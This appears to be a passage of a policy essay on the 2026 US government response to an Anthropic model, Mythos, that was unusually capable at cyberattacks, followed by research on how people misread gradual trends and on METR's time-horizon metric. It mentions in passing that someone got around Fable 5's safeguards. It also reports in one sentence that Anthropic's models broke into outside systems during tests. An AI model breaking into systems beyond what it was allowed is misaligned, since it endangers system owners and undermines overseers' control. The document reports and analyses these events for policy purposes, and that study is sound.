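Even a seven-month lead is less than half of the one that o1, the early reasoning model, had over the older trend in December 2024, and it is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But at the current pace, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it almost triples in seven.

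### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from people testing different models under the same name. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Glasswing's partners received in April. Some of the published results came from the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

AISI's results also depended on which version of Mythos it tested. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and never finished a second, harder simulation. A newer version that AISI tested later finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. The May analysis, published before the newer version's results, cited the failure on the harder simulation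 as a sign of Mythos's limits.

Saturated tests also hid part of the gap. The May analysis's strongest evidence against a large jump came from CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 known software flaws. Mythos scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, because unclear instructions make some of its tasks impossible to pass fairly. If the highest fair score is 85%, Mythos missed 1.9 points and GPT-5.5 missed 3.2, so Mythos's odds of success on a fair task (successes per failure) were about 70% better than GPT-5.5's. If 100% is possible, its odds were only 9% better. Harder benchmarks released after the May analysis showed a clear gap between the two models.

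The estimates of general ability differ mainly because they compare Mythos with different sets of models. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models. When the May analysis estimated Mythos's score on Epoch AI's scale and compared it with the scores of models from every developer, the lead shrank from five months to one or two.

*How good is Mythos?* also points out that its chart dates other models by their public release, but Mythos by its announcement. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, and using that date would shorten the lead by two months. Dating every model by its completion would be fairest, but developers rarely publish those dates.

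The evidence for a jump in skill is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, reports that the Firefox browser team fixed more security bugs in April with Mythos than in the previous fifteen months combined. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use, which meant that far more effort was going into the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on that scale.

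The curl project, which maintains widely used networking software, is a better test because its developers had already checked the software for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is a single project, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that much of the spring's surge came from the extra searching.

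Epoch AI's estimate is the best available for exploiting flaws, because it uses the April version and includes tests that models had not yet saturated. Its interval is wide, and its low end of three months is close to the May analysis's most optimistic figure of 2.6 months. Mythos therefore made a real but moderate jump in one area, with little sign of a similar jump in general ability.

The most quoted results made the jump look larger. No earlier model had finished AISI's 32-step simulation, so the success rate went from zero to three in ten. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier and which had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Counting only finished attacks is all-or-nothing scoring, like the exact-match scores that made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly. Whether an attacker finishes matters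 to a company, but the number of steps completed was a better guide to what was coming.

### What officials could have read beforehand

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was free to read and meant partly for governments. It presented the eight-month doubling time as an upper bound, so readers had reason to expect faster progress. Models had advanced from completing cyber tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 to tasks of over an hour by mid-2025. They succeeded at half of apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some tasks that usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

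An official could have extended this trend from one-hour tasks in mid-2025. If task length doubled every eight months, it would reach about two and a half hours by April 2026. Doubling every 4.7 months would bring it to a little over four hours, but AISI calculated that faster rate internally in February and published it only after testing Mythos. The report also said that models still struggled with long attacks in which several stages must succeed, the area where Mythos improved most. A careful reader would have expected AI to become a serious security problem soon, but probably not that spring.

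Epoch AI's trend line gives a rough idea of how much the jump shortened the time to prepare. The line reaches Mythos's level in November 2026, about seven months after Mythos did. Someone who started preparing in December 2025 and expected progress to follow the line would have planned for eleven months and had four. This is hindsight, because Epoch AI drew the line in June. Four months would still have been enough to hire some testers and agree with developers on how to share results.

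Washington had also made it harder for itself to learn what developers were building. When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, the government lost its system for collecting developers' safety test results. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that this system was meant to reveal the kind of risk that later alarmed the administration.

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label no American company had received before. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bailey calls the result a "self-inflicted blind spot", since a company can hardly keep the government well informed about its coming models while the government treats it like a foreign adversary.

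The quarrel probably explains less than the loss of the reporting scheme. The scheme had been gone for more than fourteen months by the time of the announcement. Hegseth applied the label at most about five weeks before the announcement, though talks between the two sides had broken down earlier in the year. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that agencies were testing Mythos by the end of April despite the label.

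### From hands-off to a ban

Before April, the administration mainly worried that rules would slow American companies down. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curb the states' power to regulate AI, and in March 2026 he proposed a national framework for AI legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its most pressing topics, including protecting children, supporting creators, defending free speech and training workers. The list does not include dangerous abilities in the models.

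Within a month of the announcement, companies with early access to Mythos had warned officials that it could endanger critical infrastructure, and the White House had begun to repair relations with Anthropic. On 5 May Politico reported that officials were circulating a 16-page draft executive order that included a system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that developers might have to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". (The Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines.) By that evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had backed away from the idea.

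Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled hours beforehand because he disliked the text. Newsday quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed an order without ceremony on 2 June.

Accounts differ on how much the text had changed. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) finds it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The best-known cut was to the government's period of early access to new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says lobbying reportedly reduced this period from 90 days to 30.

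The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's defences and set up a clearing house for software flaws. It gave them 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in its section on these models authorised a compulsory licence.

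Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a much stricter measure. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic, which had released both models that week, switched them off for all customers. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk.

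A week before the ban, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. The ban imposed that kind of cutoff on allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. The EU had been offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

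On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious use.

### Voluntary rules that few people can read

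The agencies finished their framework for testing models by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

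On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The same day the White House presented a separate industry accord signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October.

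The accord contained four commitments but no dates, which the White House published on 3 December after the task force had met the companies. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

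| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the announcement | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | 56 | Voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 66 | Binding |
| 30 June | Restrictions lifted | 84 | Promises from Anthropic |
| 1 August | Testing framework completed | 116 | Voluntary, unpublished |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | 175 | Voluntary |
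| 3 December | Dates for the accord's commitments | 240 | Voluntary |

The only formal restriction on a developer in this sequence of events lasted eighteen days. But the word "voluntary" understates the pressure on companies, which now know that the government can take a product off the market overnight. In late June, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that developers are only nominally free to release their models, because in practice they must meet standards that officials set in secret.

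### Three theories of political attention

Political scientists have long studied why governments neglect a problem for years and then act in a hurry. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described focusing events, which push an issue up the political agenda. These events are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, to a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland's main examples were natural disasters and industrial accidents.

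Mythos fits most of this description. The announcement was sudden, companies rarely call their own products too dangerous to sell, and it revealed a possible harm to anyone who depends on software. Unlike an earthquake, it came on a date Anthropic chose, and Anthropic wrote the first account of what had happened. Officials also heard from companies that had used the model, which was not available to the public.

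GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, and it was on public sale by early May, so attackers could get access to it more easily than to Mythos. Yet it caused much less alarm. Birkland's theory can explain this, because a new OpenAI product was a routine event compared with Anthropic's refusal to sell one. The response depended more on the event than on the abilities people could use.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) better explains what governments do once they are paying attention. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems people notice, policy proposals specialists have been developing, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds power. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready can push it through.

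The June order follows this pattern closely. The problem came from Mythos, and government testing of new models was already an established proposal. The government's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been developing it since the Biden administration. Politics determined which version survived. Compulsory approval lasted less than a day in public, and the voluntary version nearly failed on 21 May. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to use the same window to promote compulsory testing by outside experts, but he has not succeeded so far.

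The ban fits Kingdon's theory less well, because no group of specialists had been recommending that the government cut off foreign users of a model already on sale. Officials seem to have used a power that the Commerce Department already had. The theory allows for chance and improvisation, but this makes it hard to refute, since almost any sequence of events can look like a policy window afterwards.

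The economist Anthony Downs proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article about environmental problems. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue enters a long period of occasional attention. The institutions that governments create when public interest peaks often outlast it.

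The first three stages are easy to find. AISI was tracking the problem in 2025, the alarm came in April, and by May Trump was worried about harm to America's lead. The predicted decline has not appeared so far. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described concern about AI threats as mounting. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. In Downs's examples, people lost interest while the problem stayed much the same, but new AI models and incidents keep giving people a reason to pay attention. Eight months is still too short to reject the theory, and the task force that set the December deadlines could keep working after the public lost interest.

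Birkland's theory thus best explains the timing of the June order, and Kingdon's best explains its content, but no one could have used either theory in March to predict that a ban was coming.

### Was a quick correction good enough?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that a government which waits for a crisis may overreact, because a crackdown is the only tool it has ready, or may be unable to do anything, because the useful decisions were due months or years earlier. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary under President Biden.

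They see signs of overreaction in the proposal for drug-style approval and in the ban, and they expect hurried decisions to rest on little evidence. If officials act only on the dangers they happen to hear about, a developer that finds something alarming in its next model has a reason to keep quiet. And if civilian agencies lack the expertise to respond, security agencies will take over the task, and they tend to prefer secrecy and central control.

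Governments could be helpless if a different danger surprises them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins concede that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because companies could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Protection against biological weapons would take much longer because it requires vaccines, stockpiles and systems to detect an outbreak. A developer that publishes a dangerous open model, which anyone can download and run, cannot take it back. Exported computer chips are also hard to recover.

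A defender of the administration could answer that the government corrected itself. The June order took 56 days, compared with 39 months for the EU's AI Act. AI's cyber time horizon would grow by about 30% in 56 days if it doubled every 4.7 months. On this view, the ban was a mistake, but officials reversed it in less than three weeks, faster than a legislature could have repealed a bad law. They also avoided committing to a licensing system designed during a panic. BGR, whose clients have an interest in light regulation, called the voluntary review "a workable starting point".

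The administration's speed in lifting the ban counts in its favour, but the ban did harm that lifting it did not undo. Security teams in allied countries went almost three weeks without a tool they had been using to protect themselves. Foreign governments also learned that they can suddenly lose access to American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country in this position "can be unplugged overnight". The reversal produced no public rules, so companies still can't tell what would lead to another ban.

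The comparison with the AI Act also leaves out how much Anthropic helped by keeping the model off the market, which gave officials time to argue in April and May. Another developer could have released a similar model as soon as it was finished, and the government could not have required notice. Because this correction depended on the developer's restraint, it is weak evidence that the next one will work.

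Overreaction is the better-supported danger because it has already happened, while helplessness is still a prediction. That prediction is plausible for biology, where nobody can produce a stockpile in 56 days. Leicht and Phillips-Robins propose modest remedies: hiring technical staff, preparing tests for open models and building up biological defences before anyone needs them. Most of this would be useful even if the next model were exactly on trend.

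Open models may be the first real test of Washington's reversal. According to figures AISI cited in December 2025, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds for cyber ability, models that anyone can download would reach Mythos's April level between August and December 2026, or somewhat later because Mythos was so far ahead of the trend. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's voluntary review would leave out the cheaper open models.

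## Experiments on how people read gradual change

AISI published its trend in AI's cyber ability four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Washington changed its policy because of the announcement. Part of the reason may be that people are bad at judging gradual change. Psychologists have tested this in experiments involving lakes, epidemics and a waiting room that filled with smoke. The participants were not judging AI trends, so the effects may be larger or smaller for AI.

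### The lake that stopped freezing

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take a trend more seriously when they see it as yes-or-no outcomes. The 799 participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group saw a chart of the average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a chart of whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers matched the correlations in the two datasets so that neither chart contained a stronger trend. Everyone then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

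People who saw the lake record gave an average rating of 7.5, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. The difference was 0.40 times the typical spread of individual ratings (Cohen's d, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.54). With a difference of that size, a random person from the lake group gives a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the chart made no difference. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures.

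Grist reports that the effect remained when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures. The effect also appeared with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7), but that comparison is less well controlled. According to Hewitt's *How to break through climate apathy* (2025), participants who learned about the real lakes also learned that skating and ice fishing had declined. In the Townsville version, everyone had read about the skating.

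The researchers think the lake record works partly by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. For example, suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below a certain level. At first, a typical winter is two degrees below that level. It warms by one degree every 20 years, and individual winters vary around this trend with a standard deviation of one degree.

| Years | Warming over the period | Winters in which the lake freezes, on average |
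|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 degree | 18.5 of 20 |
| 21–40 | 1 degree | 13.7 of 20 |
| 41–60 | 1 degree | 6.3 of 20 |
| 61–80 | 1 degree | 1.5 of 20 |

The warming is steady, but the chart has an almost solid block of frozen winters at one end and an almost solid block of unfrozen ones at the other, so readers naturally see a sharp break between them. Temperatures would help correct that impression because they show how far each winter was from freezing. In a yes-or-no record, a winter that was a tenth of a degree too warm looks the same as one that was three degrees too warm. All-or-nothing scoring likewise discards information about an AI model's near misses.

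In a follow-up experiment with 398 people, the researchers asked whether participants noticed a changepoint, meaning a clear shift in the pattern, and in which year. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% reported one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, even though the temperatures rose gradually. The lake group also agreed more on the year. Computational modelling supported the same explanation.

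The illusion probably explains only part of the difference in impact ratings. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint gave higher ratings. But only 17 more people in every hundred saw one in the lake group, so seeing one would have to add more than five points to a person's rating to raise the group's average by 0.9, which is hard to believe on a scale from 1 to 10. The lake group may have seen sharper breaks, which a yes-or-no question would miss. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also acknowledges that reduced mental effort and emotional connection could play a part, and a frozen lake is easier to care about than an average temperature.

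### A month of exponential growth

People usually make the opposite mistake with exponential growth and see too little change. Suppose a country has 974 cases of an infectious disease, and the number doubles every three days. The country has about 31,000 cases after 15 days and about a million after 30, and half of that million appear in the last three days.

This scenario was close to real life in early 2020. American coronavirus infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000 in March, roughly twelve doublings. On 25 and 26 March, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, put the scenario to 459 students at Swiss universities, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering, and asked them not to use calculators. One group read that cases were growing by 26% a day, which is equivalent to doubling every three days. Their median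 estimate for day 30 was 15,000 cases, and 90% guessed too low.

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria had described this error in 1975. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, give their formula for what people believe:

believed value = α × starting value × (1 + r)^(βt)

Here r is the growth rate and t is the time. Someone with accurate beliefs has α and β equal to 1. In the 1975 experiments, α was 1 or a little above and β was typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 treats 30 days of growth as six, and would expect about 3,900 cases in the Swiss scenario. The students' median answer implies a β of about 0.39, which means they treated a month as about twelve days.

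Knowing about the bias did not keep the students from guessing too low themselves. Of those who estimated case numbers from the daily growth rate, 83% believed that most others would underestimate them. A longer series of data doesn't help either, as the title of the extrapolation study indicates.

When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, the participants extended linear trends accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential ones. This suggests that the public could extend the ECI's straight line quite well, although someone would still have to explain what another 14 points means in practice.

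Experts make smaller errors than laypeople. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate than laypeople, even those who scored well on a numeracy test, but still substantially underestimated the pandemic's extent. Todd found the same ranking among AI forecasters. The pandemic's final size also depended on lockdowns and people's behaviour, so exponential growth bias may explain only some of the experts' error.

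### Stating the same trend differently

Earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had mostly failed. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success with Americans they recruited online in the second half of March 2020. In their first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

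In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning them about this mistake and telling them that cases doubled every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the total about two weeks ahead. Those who had to work in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed in one go.

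Both corrections also increased support for social distancing, though this evidence is weaker, since chance would produce differences that large about one time in fifty (p = 0.019 and 0.024). *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* also reports that a short lesson reduced the bias and increased approval of restrictions in Germany. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their corrections worked because the virus was personally relevant and constantly in the news. Neither is true of AI benchmarks for most people, so the same corrections might have less effect.

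Schonger and Sele varied the question instead of teaching the students. They stated the growth either as a daily percentage or as a doubling time, and asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long cases would take to reach a million.

| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
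| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Large errors in case numbers correspond to smaller errors in days, but that does not account for the improvement. Someone who expects 15,000 cases after 30 days, and imagines steady percentage growth, should expect a million after about 76 days, yet the students who were asked for the time gave a median answer of 30. That could be a lucky guess at "about a month", but they also did well when the disease doubled every eight days and the correct answer was 80. Their median answer was then 80 days when the growth rate was given as a doubling time and 90 when it was given as a percentage.

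The wording mattered even more when the students estimated the benefit of slowing the disease. Lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight would avoid about 985,000 cases in the first month and delay the millionth case by about 50 days. The students' median estimate of cases avoided was 8,600 when growth was given as a percentage and 82,000 when it was given as a doubling time. Their median estimate of the time gained was 60 days with percentages and 50 days with doubling times. Time gained is also more useful to a legislator, who can compare it with the lead time of a law.

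The design of a chart can have a similar effect. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear scale and an axis tall enough for a more advanced outbreak, which squeezed the early growth into the bottom. A logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same height, made their estimates more accurate, especially at the slower growth rates. AI charts can have the same problem. If a linear chart of time horizons is tall enough for GPT-5, GPT-4 appears at less than 4% of the chart's height.

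Better charts may not change what people want governments to do. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found that scale affected all three, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* found no effect on support for lockdowns.

### Smoke in the waiting room

People can also notice a danger and still do nothing because nobody around them reacts. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. They ended the test after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to obscure vision.

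Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) left to report the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of those ten reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working. In another version, three real participants sat together, and someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a person alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups.

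The samples were small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. With one of ten people reporting, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, still far below 75%. The effect may be weaker in other emergencies. Peter Fischer and colleagues' *The bystander-effect* (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping on average, but less so when the situation was clearly dangerous.

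Students who had not reported the smoke later told the researchers they had taken it for steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Their companions' calm seems to have changed what they thought was happening. Fear of looking foolish may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. That uncertainty became important when people applied the experiment to AI.

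### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Yudkowsky used the experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that people in the smoky room hide their own worry while checking whether others look worried, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is no emergency. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but it gets people to move because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to feel embarrassed about leaving.

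Yudkowsky then argued that no signal will make concern about AGI respectable before it arrives. Experts do not agree on which achievement would show that AGI was close, and even the people who make a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright reportedly told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. That prediction only just held, because researchers reached 90% in the second half of 2019. Yudkowsky concluded that people should act on the evidence that already exists instead of waiting for such a signal.

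In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubted that embarrassment is what mainly holds people back, because other people's calm can also be real, if misleading, information. She added that people often act on risks without any equivalent of a fire alarm. For example, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. She argued that signals vary in strength, that evidence and public discussion can gradually make a concern acceptable, and that people can make it easier to speak up without waiting for one decisive event.

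Events since 2021 support Grace's view that concern about AI can become respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. These people probably no longer fear looking foolish when they voice their concern.

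Yudkowsky's claim about timing has held up better. Anthropic's staff and the American public still disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by 2030, and no single achievement has settled the question. Mythos worked much like a fire alarm for one danger, cyberattacks, and the response was fast, but officials began preparing only after the model existed. The dispute is now more about whether people's worry will lead to action early enough than about whether they will feel able to worry.

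### Getting attention with a break that did not happen

Yes-or-no charts might get that attention sooner, but partly by suggesting a break that did not happen. Rachit Dubey, who worked on the lake study, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", because both charts show the same trend. Both charts are accurate, but his team's follow-up experiment found that the yes-or-no version can still leave people believing there was a break.

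The lake study cannot show whether that false belief made people's overall judgement better or worse, because a rating of impact from 1 to 10 has no correct answer. *Know Your Stripes?* used questions that did have correct answers to test climate stripes, which show temperatures as coloured bars from blue to red. It found that the stripes did not improve people's knowledge of past or predicted temperatures. Participants already believed warming was much greater than the records show, and those seeing the stripes for the first time overestimated it even more. Anyone who wants to correct public beliefs about AI should therefore first find out whether people underestimate or overestimate how fast it is progressing.

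Yes-or-no reporting is still useful when the threshold matters in practice. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey says that a switch from freezing to not freezing "captures a threshold". Skaters need ice, whatever the average temperature. Reporting that an AI model can now complete a whole attack on a simulated company network is likewise accurate and useful, but it would be a mistake to infer that the skill appeared overnight. A legislator who believes that may focus on the one model that crossed the threshold and expect a long quiet period before another does.

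Yes-or-no records also give poor early warning. Participants in the lake study saw all 80 years at once. In the example above, someone looking at only the first 20 years would see only one or two years in which the lake didn't freeze, although the climate had already warmed by a degree. All-or-nothing AI tests give poor early warning for the same reason.

Saying how long AI will take to reach a threshold makes the danger concrete without falsely suggesting a sudden jump. AISI could have presented its eight-month doubling time as a forecast that models would reach eight-hour cyber tasks by about mid-2027. That forecast is probably easier to understand than a doubling time alone, but officials would still have been relying on a growth rate that was already out of date. Mythos reached eight-hour tasks in the spring of 2026.

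## Published trend measures and advance notices as early warning

Officials who want to prepare before AI reaches a given level of ability need a regularly updated measure. The best known is METR's chart of time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete at a stated success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

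Developers also sometimes warn about a single model or discovery. OpenAI did so in 2019 when it held back a text generator, and OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint warning in December 2026 after their models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

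A model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and six in later ones. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1 and a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours.

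In the last step, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) found that horizons were doubling every seven months, at a time when the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted about seven hours. The trend gave warning that models would handle much longer tasks, but the reported horizon was almost four times as long as predicted, insofar as the old and new tasks are comparable.

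The doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Errors in the horizon matter less for planning than errors in the doubling time, because at the current pace a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves a forecast date by only about four months. Stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could affect the doubling time too.

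### What a 27-hour horizon means

A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model works alone. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

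The comparison is also with a newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day, who would be slower than someone who already knows the project. Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, and METR (2026) reports in a note on the measure's limits that they are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

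Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. METR's note says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. If k is 1, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length, which gives these figures for a 27-hour horizon:

| Success rate needed | Longest task at that rate | Months until that rate extends to 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
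| 50% | 27 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 7 |
| 90% | 3 hours | 11 |
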